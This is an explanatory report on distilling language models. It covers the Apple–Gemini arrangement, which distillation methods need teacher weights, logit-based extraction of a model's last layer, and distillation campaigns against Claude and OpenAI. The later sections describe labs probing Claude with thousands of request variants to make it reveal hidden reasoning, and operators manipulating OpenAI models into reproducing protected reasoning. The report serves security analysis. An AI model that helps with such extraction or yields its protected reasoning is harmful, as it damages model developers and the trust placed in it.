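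In March, the technology news site The Information reported that Apple could distill Gemini, citing a person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* quotes the report's central claim, that Apple has "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities". "Its own" most naturally means Apple's, and The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* reads it that way. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) rewords the sentence to say that Google gives Apple the access, so "its own" could equally mean Google's there. All three articles relay the same report, so their agreement that Apple has full access is not independent evidence.

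Separate press reports give some support to the idea that Apple has a copy of Gemini. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an earlier newsletter article, relayed Bloomberg's reporting that Apple would get a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion weights, modified to run on Apple's servers. A more capable model would follow and might run on Google's servers. The article also relayed a *Financial Times* report that the deal was a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. These press reports described plans and were more about running Siri than distillation.

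The March articles are also unclear about what Apple takes from the teacher. They report that Apple gives Gemini tasks and trains small models on its answers and written reasoning, which would require only a sampling interface. 9to5Mac adds that the students can learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations. Taken literally, this would require access to Gemini's hidden states or weights. But MacRumors describes the same benefit as a result of training on Gemini's answers and reasoning, so 9to5Mac may be loosely describing the same process. Both articles report that Apple can modify Gemini, which it could do with the weights or through a fine-tuning service that Google runs.

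Apple presented the finished models in June. Its vice-president for AI, Amar Subramanya, told journalists that Apple had "refined" four of the five using outputs from Google's most advanced Gemini models, according to a MacRumors report quoted in MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). This is the best evidence that the distillation took place, because it comes from a named executive. It does not show that Apple held Gemini's weights, since "outputs" could mean text or probabilities sent by Google's servers.

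At the same briefing, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, denied that Apple uses any of the models Google deploys to its own customers. His denial was about the models Apple runs in its products, so Apple could still have used one of those Google models as a teacher.

In its written announcement, Apple describes the five models as custom-built in collaboration with Google but does not mention distillation. It lists synthetic data, which can include text written by other models, among its training materials. It also says that pre-training, the first and longest stage, took place on cloud TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and rents out. Apple has not said where it did the later stages, but if it also did them in Google's cloud, it could have distilled Gemini without moving the teacher to its own data centres.

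The fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is the most capable and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of the hardware, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple says these measures are meant to keep users' data private, including from Google. Google Cloud (2026) also describes a platform for serving Apple's models. Neither source covers the distillation process or the security of Gemini's weights.

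Apple has confirmed that it trained models on Gemini's outputs. Anonymous sources say that Gemini's weights are also in Apple's data centres, but neither company has confirmed this. Where the weights are matters to Google because it can shut off a service when the contract ends, but would have to rely on Apple to protect a copy of the weights and then delete it.

The location of the students is much clearer. One of the four, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion weights, the same number as the student assumed earlier. Apple stores it in the device's flash memory and activates between 1 and 4 billion weights at a time. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) reported in October that the latest version of macOS had put the model on every Mac that can run Apple Intelligence. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so Simon examined the model only from the outside, by watching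 which parts of the files the Mac read and how much memory and power it used. A thief could ignore the licence, and the files are already on customers' computers.

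## Which distillation methods work without direct access to the teacher's weights?

Most distillation methods work without direct access to the teacher's weights. Ordinary distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and trains the student using only the teacher's outputs, so a company can run the teacher on separate machines and send the outputs to the machines training the student. The exceptions are methods that build the student from the teacher's weights or train the two models together. Some other methods use the teacher's hidden states, which a company can export without exporting the whole model.

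| Method | Least access that suffices | What is lost with less access |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's answers | Text | This is already the minimum |
| Sparse logits for a fixed text | About 12 sampled tokens per position, or a longer list of top probabilities | The student needs much more text to learn the same thing |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities of up to about 17 tokens that the student names | The student learns from text it did not write |
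| Exact matching over the whole vocabulary | Full logits, or hidden states plus the prediction head | Some bias or noise, often small but sometimes large |
| Matching hidden states | Hidden states, sometimes compressed | A few points of accuracy if the models have the same design, possibly nothing if the student is smaller |
| Draft models that read internal features | Hidden states, in training and in use | The draft model has to be larger |
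| Pruning the teacher | Weights | The student needs another starting point and far more training |
| Joint training | Weights | The student learns from slightly outdated versions of the teacher |

A company can use methods that need the teacher's weights without giving those weights to the student's team. The security team can review a program, run it inside the protected boundary (the machines, networks and people allowed to hold the teacher's weights) and release only the result. This suits jobs whose code rarely changes.

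Distillation can achieve a lot with only the teacher's text. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), for example, distills reasoning from two large Chinese models using only their published solutions, without weights, logits or the models' hidden reasoning. It is harder to say how much more than text a logit interface must return for the student to benefit from the teacher's probabilities.

### Keeping a few probabilities per token

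Developers usually keep only a few probabilities, known as sparse logits, at each position. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proved that keeping the k highest, the obvious choice, gives the student the wrong target.

Take the earlier example in which the teacher gives "hot" a probability of 0.7, "cold" 0.2 and "ready" 0.1, and suppose the developer keeps only the top two. Write p for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's, and m for the total probability kept, here 0.9. With forward KL, the correction to the student's logit for token i is proportional to

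pᵢ − m · qᵢ

where pᵢ counts as zero for any token the developer dropped. With the full list, m is 1 and the correction is the usual pᵢ − qᵢ. Now suppose the student already agrees with the teacher exactly. Full probabilities would leave it alone, but the top two raise "hot" by 0.07 and "cold" by 0.02, and lower "ready" by 0.09. The corrections stop only when the student gives "hot" 0.78, "cold" 0.22 and "ready" nothing. The student ends up overconfident about the likely tokens and never produces the unlikely ones.

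Anshumann and colleagues fix this by choosing the tokens at random. At each position, they draw 50 tokens from the teacher's probabilities and save how often each one came up. A token with a probability of 0.2 comes up ten times on average. Every token's average share of the draws equals its probability, however rare the token is, so the average correction is exactly pᵢ − qᵢ. Training on a single sampled token gives the same average correction, but averaging 50 draws cuts the variance of the target to a fiftieth.

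The 50 draws contain only about 12 different tokens because the likely ones come up repeatedly. Each token and its count fit in three bytes, so each position takes about 36 bytes. A trillion tokens would therefore take about 36 terabytes, compared with 384 terabytes for the 64 probabilities per position assumed earlier.

The largest experiment distilled Llama-3-8B into a student with 3 billion weights, using 100 billion tokens of web text. In the results below, calibration error measures the gap between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Lower is better for both calibration error and loss.

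| What the student learned from | Loss | Calibration error | Score on language tasks after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone, no teacher | 2.37 | 0.3% | 54.5 |
| Top 12 probabilities | 2.50 | 4.7% | 57.7 |
| Top 50 probabilities | 2.40 | 1.8% | 58.3 |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 0.2% | 59.4 |
| Full probabilities | 2.34 | 0.2% | 58.4 |

Students trained on the teacher's top 12 probabilities had worse loss and calibration than students trained without a teacher, while those trained on 12 sampled tokens did about as well as those trained on the full list. In a smaller test, even the top 300 probabilities recovered only 77 per cent of the gain from full probabilities. Adding just one entry for the combined probability of everything omitted partly fixes this. With 50 tokens, it raised the share of the gain recovered from 5 to 59 per cent.

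Sampling also has a security advantage because the saved data are only counts. A service that can draw several next tokens at each position of a fixed text could supply these counts without returning any probabilities. However, no published test has used the method at the scale of a commercial model, and the largest students in these experiments had 3 billion weights.

### Why later studies disagree about the top k

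*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, a paper from NVIDIA, reports no such penalty. The researchers distilled a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights into one with 1.7 billion, using about 906 million tokens of written reasoning and answers. They varied the number of teacher probabilities kept, from the whole vocabulary of 151,936 tokens down to 15. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, students averaged 47.4 per cent with the full vocabulary and 47.7 per cent with 15 tokens. The experiment is a fair comparison of the signals, but all of these students scored below the original 1.7-billion-weight model, so it gives little reason to use this particular training.

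NVIDIA's Nemotron models needed more tokens. With 13 or 26 tokens, the student failed to write the marker that ends its reasoning, so the researchers could not grade it. With 131 tokens, it scored within 0.4 points of a student trained on the full vocabulary.

The two studies measured different things. At 15 tokens, the Qwen student's probabilities had moved further from the teacher's full list, but on the exam it always wrote its most likely token, so its score depended only on the top of the list. Anshumann and colleagues measured the probabilities directly and trained their students from scratch. Even their top-12 student, which had a worse loss than the student trained without a teacher, beat it on language tasks. A developer who cares mainly about exam-style answers can therefore use fewer tokens than one who needs accurate probabilities.

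The NVIDIA researchers also used a different loss, which rescales both models' kept probabilities to sum to 1. This avoids pushing the omitted tokens towards zero, but *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows that it does not control how much total probability the student gives them. In the paper's example, teacher and student start with the same probabilities for 12 tokens, and the developer keeps four that together have a probability of 80 per cent. Lowering each of those four logits in the student by ln 6 cuts their total to 40 per cent without changing the ratios between them. The rescaled loss stays at zero, although the student's total for the other eight tokens has risen from 20 to 60 per cent. Adding an entry for the omitted tokens' combined probability would expose this error.

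Khanbayov and Kurban saw the same drift in real training. They distilled an 8-billion-weight Llama model into one with 1 billion, keeping 256 tokens. After 500 steps, the student gave 7.8 per cent of its probability to tokens outside the list, compared with 4.7 per cent for a student trained on the full vocabulary and 2.2 per cent for the teacher. Adding ordinary next-token training reduced the 7.8 per cent to 5.4. The choice of models mattered more than k. Across three Qwen3 pairs, the student's divergence from the teacher varied by a factor of 1.9, while raising k from 64 to 1,024 for the worst pair reduced it by a factor of only 1.13. Sparse logits therefore look good enough for training on a fixed text, especially if the developer samples the tokens or includes some ordinary training.

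### Scoring the student's own text

Using only the teacher's top tokens is riskier in on-policy distillation, because the student often writes tokens to which the teacher gives little probability, and the list may omit them. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that a fixed number of top tokens covers less of the teacher's probability on student-written text than on teacher-written text. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a student on-policy with the teacher's top 100 tokens. Compared with training on the full vocabulary, the student's divergence from the teacher was 8 per cent higher at positions where the teacher was confident and almost seven times as high where the teacher was unsure.

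Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, traced a change in a student's behaviour to a single missing token. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen student with two teachers, one specialised in calling software tools and the other in answering directly. The teachers' interface returned only the 32 most likely tokens. On prompts that called for a direct answer, those tokens held 99.99 per cent of the teacher's probability, but they included the token that starts a tool call on only 0.4 per cent of prompts, and that token's median rank was about 237. Training therefore had no direct way to correct a student that rated this token too highly, and the student called a tool in 14.2 per cent of the cases where it should have answered directly.

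Adding the teacher's score for that one token at every position cut the rate to 3.7 per cent. It also made the student too cautious, lowering the share of necessary tool calls it made from 91.5 to 79.1 per cent. Raising k to 256 would still have missed the token on almost half the prompts. Combining the teacher's top 32 tokens with the student's top 32 included it every time and required an average of only 38 tokens.

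Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, also let the student determine which tokens the teacher scores. The teacher scores the student's 16 most likely tokens, plus the token the student wrote if it is not among them. Because the student drew that token at random from its own probabilities, it represents all the omitted tokens and, on average, removes the bias from leaving them out. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a student with 4 billion weights averaged 45.1 per cent with this method, compared with 40.7 per cent using either the top 16 alone or the written token alone. The teacher scored 47.7 per cent. Meng and colleagues did not test the full vocabulary because of the cost.

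A teacher service can support this with a simple request format. The trainer sends a text and up to 17 token IDs for each position, and the service returns one log-probability for each ID. It doesn't need to return the full logits or anything from inside the model.

Some developers still prefer to use the teacher's logits for the full vocabulary. DeepSeek chose this for stability, and *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) argues that matching probabilities loses information about unlikely tokens that the raw logits contain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same way of avoiding sending full logits as DeepSeek's. The training machines receive hidden states instead and compute the logits with a copy of the teacher's prediction head.

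A company could avoid exporting that part of the teacher by sending the student's hidden states and prediction head into the protected boundary instead. A fixed program there would compute the exact KL divergence and return only the corrections. This calculation is routine. Zhao and colleagues wrote software that does it exactly, working through the vocabulary in blocks without storing the full logits.

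### Can a separate teacher keep up?

In on-policy training, the teacher has to process text as fast as the student generates it. Suppose the student generates 256 answers of 8,000 tokens each in every training step, and a step takes five minutes. The teacher then has to process about 6,800 tokens per second, roughly a third of the throughput assumed earlier for one group of machines.

Separating the teacher from the student can make training faster. In *DeltaPrompts* (2026), running a teacher with 235 billion weights and its student in turn on the same machines slowed distillation considerably. The researchers moved the teacher to its own server, which let them process about 512 answers in parallel on one node of Nvidia GB200 chips. Xiaomi also ran its teachers separately, which added almost no time. Nvidia found that using saved probabilities instead of a live teacher shortened each training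 step by 38 per cent.

If the teacher and student run on separate systems, those systems have to agree on details. In a test for *DeltaPrompts*, two common software packages running the same weights on the same text gave log-probabilities that differed by 0.04 on average. Anshumann and colleagues lost part of the benefit of distillation when the teacher and student were given documents packed together in different orders, because the teacher's probabilities reflected a different context. Matching the order fixed the problem. Engineers can solve such problems, but can find them more easily when both models are in the same program.

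Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can cause a bigger mismatch. If the teacher treats "Canberra" as one token and the student splits it into two, their lists of probabilities don't line up. Training on text avoids this, since the student can split the teacher's answers in its own way. For hidden states, *OPMD* (2026) describes giving both models the same text and letting each split it separately. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* lists KDFlow, a tool that supports distillation between models with different tokenizers. None of these methods requires the student's team to hold the teacher's weights. A company that makes both models can also give them the same tokenizer.

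### Students cut from the teacher

Pruning requires the teacher's weights because it makes a small model by deleting parts of a large one. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's version, Minitron. The software runs 1,024 text samples through the teacher and records how strongly each part responds. It ranks the parts, removes the least important and trims the weight tables to fit. The developer then distills the original model into what remains.

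NVIDIA used pruning and distillation to cut a model with 15 billion weights down to 8 billion and 4 billion. After distillation on 1.8 billion tokens, students pruned to the size of an earlier 8-billion-weight model had losses of about 2.05 to 2.16, compared with 3.95 for a student that started from random weights. The finished 8-billion-weight model trained on 94 billion tokens and scored 63.8 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge test. NVIDIA's previous model of that size trained on 3.8 trillion tokens, about forty times as many, and scored 54.7 per cent. The older model came from a different generation, though, so pruning may not explain the whole difference. Including the training of the large model, the method reduced the compute needed for the whole family by a factor of 1.8. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the same method to a Polish model with 11 billion weights.

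With only the teacher's outputs, a company can distill into a small model that it already has or trains from scratch. This works, but it gives up the head start of building the student from the teacher's weights. That head start may be worth trillions of tokens of training the first time, though later students can reuse the same small model.

Pruning also suits a fixed program. Scoring the parts requires no training, only forward passes over a small sample, and the later distillation needs only the teacher's outputs. However, the pruned student that the program releases consists of weights taken or computed from the teacher. An engineer may need to try several shapes before settling on one, and Muralidharan and colleagues compared up to 20. If the engineer could choose which parts to keep each time, repeated requests could extract most of the teacher piece by piece. The program should rank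 the parts once and always remove them in the same order, so that a smaller student consists mostly of weights already in a larger one. It should also limit the size and number of students it releases.

### Matching the teacher's internal states

Some methods train the student to reproduce the teacher's hidden states at many layers. *OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on-policy with two models of the same design, each with 1.5 billion weights. On AIME 2024, the teacher scored 50.8 per cent. The student scored 49.8 per cent when it matched hidden states, 47.1 when it matched probabilities for 16 tokens, and 42.3 when it matched them for one token. Matching hidden states also took about 31 per cent less time.

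The accuracy advantage of hidden states disappeared when the student was smaller than the teacher, which is what companies usually want. Yang and colleagues distilled a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights into one with 1.7 billion weights and fewer, narrower layers. Averaged over three sets of competition problems, the student trained on hidden states scored 11.2 per cent and the one trained with the one-token method scored 15.3 per cent. The hidden-state student wrote much shorter answers, about 5,300 tokens against 16,000, and the two tied when only the best of 16 attempts counted. Both scored far below the teacher's 35.9 per cent, so the ranking could change with better-trained students. On this evidence, a company making a smaller model would lose little accuracy by using only the teacher's outputs.

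A fixed program could also handle much of this work. The two models' hidden states had different widths, so Yang and colleagues compressed the teacher's to eight numbers per layer, using a projection they calculated once and then froze. A program inside the protected boundary could apply the projection and release 224 numbers per token, eight for each of the student's 28 layers. *OPMD* is harder to confine because it trains its projections by testing how the teacher's internal states change the student's output. A company would have to bring a copy of the student inside the boundary for that training.

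### Draft models that speed up the teacher

Companies also train small models to make the teacher run faster. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and keeps those it accepts. As *RADAR* (2025) explains, the original version uses a separate small language model, which a company can distill from outputs alone. In Anshumann and colleagues' largest experiment, the teacher accepted 73.2 per cent of proposals from the student trained on 12 sampled tokens, and 73.4 per cent from the one trained on full probabilities.

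Newer draft models take the teacher's hidden states as input. *EAGLE-3* (2025) combines states from low, middle and high layers, and *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) trains draft models for Llama 3 and 4 on hidden states and logits. Because the teacher has already done most of the computation, the draft model can be very small. *LK Losses* (2026) uses a single-layer draft model even for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. A draft model that uses only the teacher's outputs has to be a complete language model, which takes more memory and more computation for each proposed token.

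Access to the teacher matters less for security here, because a draft model of this kind needs the teacher's hidden states every time it runs. It has to stay next to the teacher anyway, so the company can train it there too. Some versions share the teacher's prediction head, according to *RASD* (2025). The training code can still be separate. *SpecForge* (2026) describes an open-source tool for training draft models that runs the teacher first to produce the hidden states. The paper criticises earlier tools for wrapping both models in one program, when the teacher can have trillions of weights and the draft model only one layer.

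### Teachers that change during training

An interface suits a frozen teacher, but developers sometimes want to adjust the teacher for the student's benefit. Anshumann and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B barely helped a small student on a new collection of web text, lowering its loss from 2.99 to 2.98. After they trained the teacher on 50 billion tokens of the same text, the student reached 2.96. Adjusting the teacher requires write access to its weights, but only once, before distillation starts, so the team that already holds the teacher can do it.

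In full joint training, both models change at every step, and the software has to hold both sets of weights. The company could instead load a new version of the teacher into the service every few hundred steps. The student would then learn from a slightly outdated teacher, which matters less when the teacher changes slowly. Joint training is also a poor fit for a fixed program, because researchers keep revising their training code. If a company wants full joint training, the teacher's own team should run the whole job on machines that already hold the weights.

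Yang and colleagues describe self-distillation methods, in which the teacher is the student itself with extra information in its prompt, such as the correct solution. The two share the same weights, so an interface between them would not protect the weights.

### Does distillation require raw weight access?

Engineers argue for raw access mostly because it speeds up their work. When both models run in one program, as in the live setup that *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) describes, the full probabilities are always available. A researcher can try a new loss without asking another team to change an interface. Problems such as mismatched contexts are easier to spot, and nobody has to decide in advance which hidden states might be useful. An interface that returns only the top 32 tokens can also introduce faults that its users would struggle to diagnose, such as Shen and colleagues'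 missing tool-call token.

These drawbacks are real, but they don't show that distillation needs the weights. The same live setup also needs the most memory and computation, and large projects have separated the models for efficiency alone. For example, *A Unified Per-Token Gating Family for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a 32-billion-weight teacher that runs as a separate service and sends only per-token probabilities to the trainer. For standard students, the published losses from a well-designed narrow interface are small. A service that scores any token the student sends would have avoided the tool-call fault.

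Pruning and joint training do require direct access to the teacher's weights, but even then the weights can stay with the team that already has them. For other methods, the main drawback of restricting access is that researchers have to wait when they want something the interface doesn't offer. The company can shorten the wait by letting them develop new methods on models that need no protection. Almost every experiment described here used openly available models. Once a method works on those, the security team can review it before it runs on the teacher.

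## What could a thief learn from the teacher's outputs?

Even if the teacher is behind an interface, a thief who obtains its outputs could train a new model on them, just as the company does. With enough output probabilities, the thief could also work out some of the teacher's weights. Researchers have recovered only a tiny part of a model this way, so the outputs are mainly valuable as training data.

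### How logits reveal the last layer

The prediction head W turns the hidden state h into logits. The length of h, called the model's width, is much smaller than the number of logits. In a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 16,384, only 16,384 of the logits can vary independently, and those determine the rest.

A tiny model shows how outputs can reveal the width of a model's hidden state. Suppose its vocabulary has three tokens, its hidden state is two numbers, a and b, and its prediction head turns them into the logits a, b and a + b. Three of its outputs might be (1, 2, 3), (4, −1, 3) and (0, 5, 5). Anyone who sees enough of these lists can notice that the third logit is always the sum of the first two. Two numbers determine each list, so the width must be 2.

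The same rule nearly determines W. What remains unknown is how the model represents the two numbers internally, because a different hidden state with a different head can produce the same logits. For any invertible matrix G,

z = Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

so the logits cannot show whether the head is W or WG. This is what it means to recover the last layer "up to a linear transformation". Returning the full list of probabilities instead of logits barely helps, since the logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for the whole list.

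Two groups discovered this weakness independently. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested it on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. For under $20 in queries, they recovered the entire prediction heads of two small models, ada and babbage, and found the models' widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that width at about 4,096.

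OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, rather than full logits. But it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, and an attacker could combine the two features to recover the rest. After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block it or make it more expensive.

The thief would get only a small part of the model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 16,384, the last layer holds about 2.1 billion weights, or 0.2 per cent of a trillion-weight teacher. The thief would still be missing G, which has 268 million entries. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, whose calculations are nonlinear, and no immediate practical harm from losing this one, although a thief could use the width to guess at the model's total size. They made that judgement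 in 2024, and a company that relies on it should keep checking that it still holds.

A company can also design its own teacher service to avoid the problem. The method needs at least as many logits for each text as the model's width, so the 12 to 64 probabilities per position that a company might save are far too few. A live service that scores whichever tokens the trainer names is riskier, because someone could build up the full list by repeatedly sending the same text with different tokens.

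The company can prevent this by limiting how many different tokens it scores for any one text. Carlini and colleagues considered a similar limit for public services, but the provider would have to track every customer's queries, and an attacker could spread requests over many accounts. An in-house service has few users, all known to the company, and normal training rarely needs to score the same text twice. The limit would not help a system like DeepSeek's, which copies the prediction head to the student's machines.

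### What outsiders have collected as text

Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs were a greater threat than distillation. Events in 2026 suggest that distillation is the much greater threat. According to the national security publication Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported in February that outsiders had tried to distill their models. Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini.

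Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which gave it a training signal for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

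In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. Either the campaign had grown sharply or Anthropic had found traffic that it missed earlier. The table combines Anthropic's February and September accounts.

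| Company | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count; ran a Claude and OpenAI reseller through a shell company |
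| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot showed its customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train on.

The US government has backed the accusations. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies: StepFun and the five in the table other than Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and estimate that the campaigns total billions of tokens.

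China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They quoted Tian Feng, who saw the accusation as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

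Outsiders can check little of the evidence. In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with Anthropic's technology. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. The agencies' advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1 came out. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall.

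Most of this dispute is about who sent the traffic, whether sending it was wrong, and how much it explains China's progress. Those questions matter little to a company deciding how carefully to guard its own outputs. Anthropic counted the exchanges on its own systems, and whoever was behind them went to great trouble and expense to get only text.

Other evidence suggests that this much text is worth having. The student in the Thinking Machines experiments needed teacher-written answers to only 400,000 prompts to solve most of the AIME 2024 problems. Alibaba's reported total of exchanges is more than 370 times that number, although many of the exchanges in these campaigns were not training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and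 tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered, but it gives no figures. However, Kratsios told the president that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Both claims can be true, because a student can improve a great deal and still fall short of its teacher.

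### The hunt for hidden reasoning

Many of these campaigns targeted the model's written reasoning, which customers don't normally see. A modern model writes out this reasoning before it answers, often at much greater length than the answer. The text is valuable for training because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, partly to make transcripts less useful for distillation.

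One lab distilling Claude tried to get around this by sending more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find which ones made Claude reveal its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to have Claude write out reasoning from an earlier session, and Anthropic is changing its service in response.

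OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a similar attempt, beginning in early July, to extract the protected reasoning of the company's models. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption, compromising a database or getting direct access to stored conversations. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

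### Why the company's own store is a better target

A thief who copied an internal store of the teacher's outputs could skip most of this work. The store may hold the teacher's full reasoning, because the company wants its own student to learn from it, and may also hold the teacher's probabilities.

The thief would also avoid the limits that slow customers down. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account, while Anthropic kept banning the accounts. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, all 151 million exchanges would take up about 1.2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second data-centre connection could copy that in about 16 minutes.

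A finished store also saves a thief work, because it contains prompts that the company chose and answers that passed its checks. Outsiders have to invent prompts, throw out bad answers and clean up the rest. The answers they collect may also be sabotaged. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and they report that the Chinese companies have built systems to detect this. A company can't alter the answers in its own store this way without harming its own student.

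Theft of the teacher's stored outputs is most serious when the company has not released the teacher. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Because outsiders can't query such a model, stealing its stored outputs may be their only chance to train on them short of stealing the weights.

Answers with full reasoning are the easiest for a thief to use, since any model can train on them with ordinary software. A store like Google's for Gemini Flash includes the teacher's probabilities, which are hard to use when training a student with a different tokenizer. Without them, the store is just a large collection of text. The scores in an on-policy store apply to text that the company's own student wrote, so they are most useful to someone training a similar student.

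### Access, encryption and deletion

Some of the usual methods for protecting sensitive data don't work well with distillation. Training software has to read the whole store of teacher outputs, perhaps several times, so an alarm for unusually large downloads would go off during normal work. It makes more sense to control where the data can go, by letting only the training machines read the store in bulk and giving researchers small samples for checking. The company would also have to restrict those machines' outside connections, in case someone tampers with the training code.

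Encryption protects discarded disks, backups and data moving between machines. It does not stop a thief who controls a program that holds the key, and the training software must hold it. The attacks on hidden reasoning exploited the same weakness without breaking OpenAI's encryption, because the model could read the protected text and repeat it. The company can reduce this risk for the store by using confidential computing, which RAND recommends for weights, so that the hardware releases the key only to approved code.

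Deletion protects against every thief but is the least convenient measure. A saved dataset is valuable partly because the company can reuse it for other students, and engineers may need it to find out why a student misbehaves. The company could keep the prompts and delete the probabilities and reasoning once training ends, but it would have to run the teacher again if it needed them later. Old outputs probably lose value as better models appear, as MiniMax's rapid switch to the newest Claude suggests. That is a reason to delete old stores on a schedule, once the company has little use for them, and to guard the newest ones most closely. Deletion also has to cover backups and any copies on training machines. If the company encrypts each store with a separate key, it can make every encrypted copy of a store unreadable by destroying that store's key.

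### Watermarks that survive training

If the teacher's stored outputs leak anyway, a watermark may help the company prove that someone trained on them. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a common type. At each position, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. One example passage contains 28, while the same length of human writing would contain about 9.

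A student trained on such text picks up some of the same preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and Fernandez (2024) fine-tuned models on instructions and answers written by another model. When they could examine the new model's weights, they detected this training even if only 5 per cent of the text was watermarked. The p-value was below 0.00001, so a model without such training would produce evidence this strong less than once in 100,000 tests. This is encouraging for a company whose text might make up only a small part of a thief's dataset. But a thief may keep the new model private or offer it only through an interface, which makes the test harder.

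A thief can also weaken the watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) confirms that students learn watermarks from text, but finds that further training on ordinary text removes them. Watermarks that distort the text less also take many more examples to learn. The company would therefore have to choose between a subtle watermark that a student may not learn and a stronger one that affects the quality of its training data.

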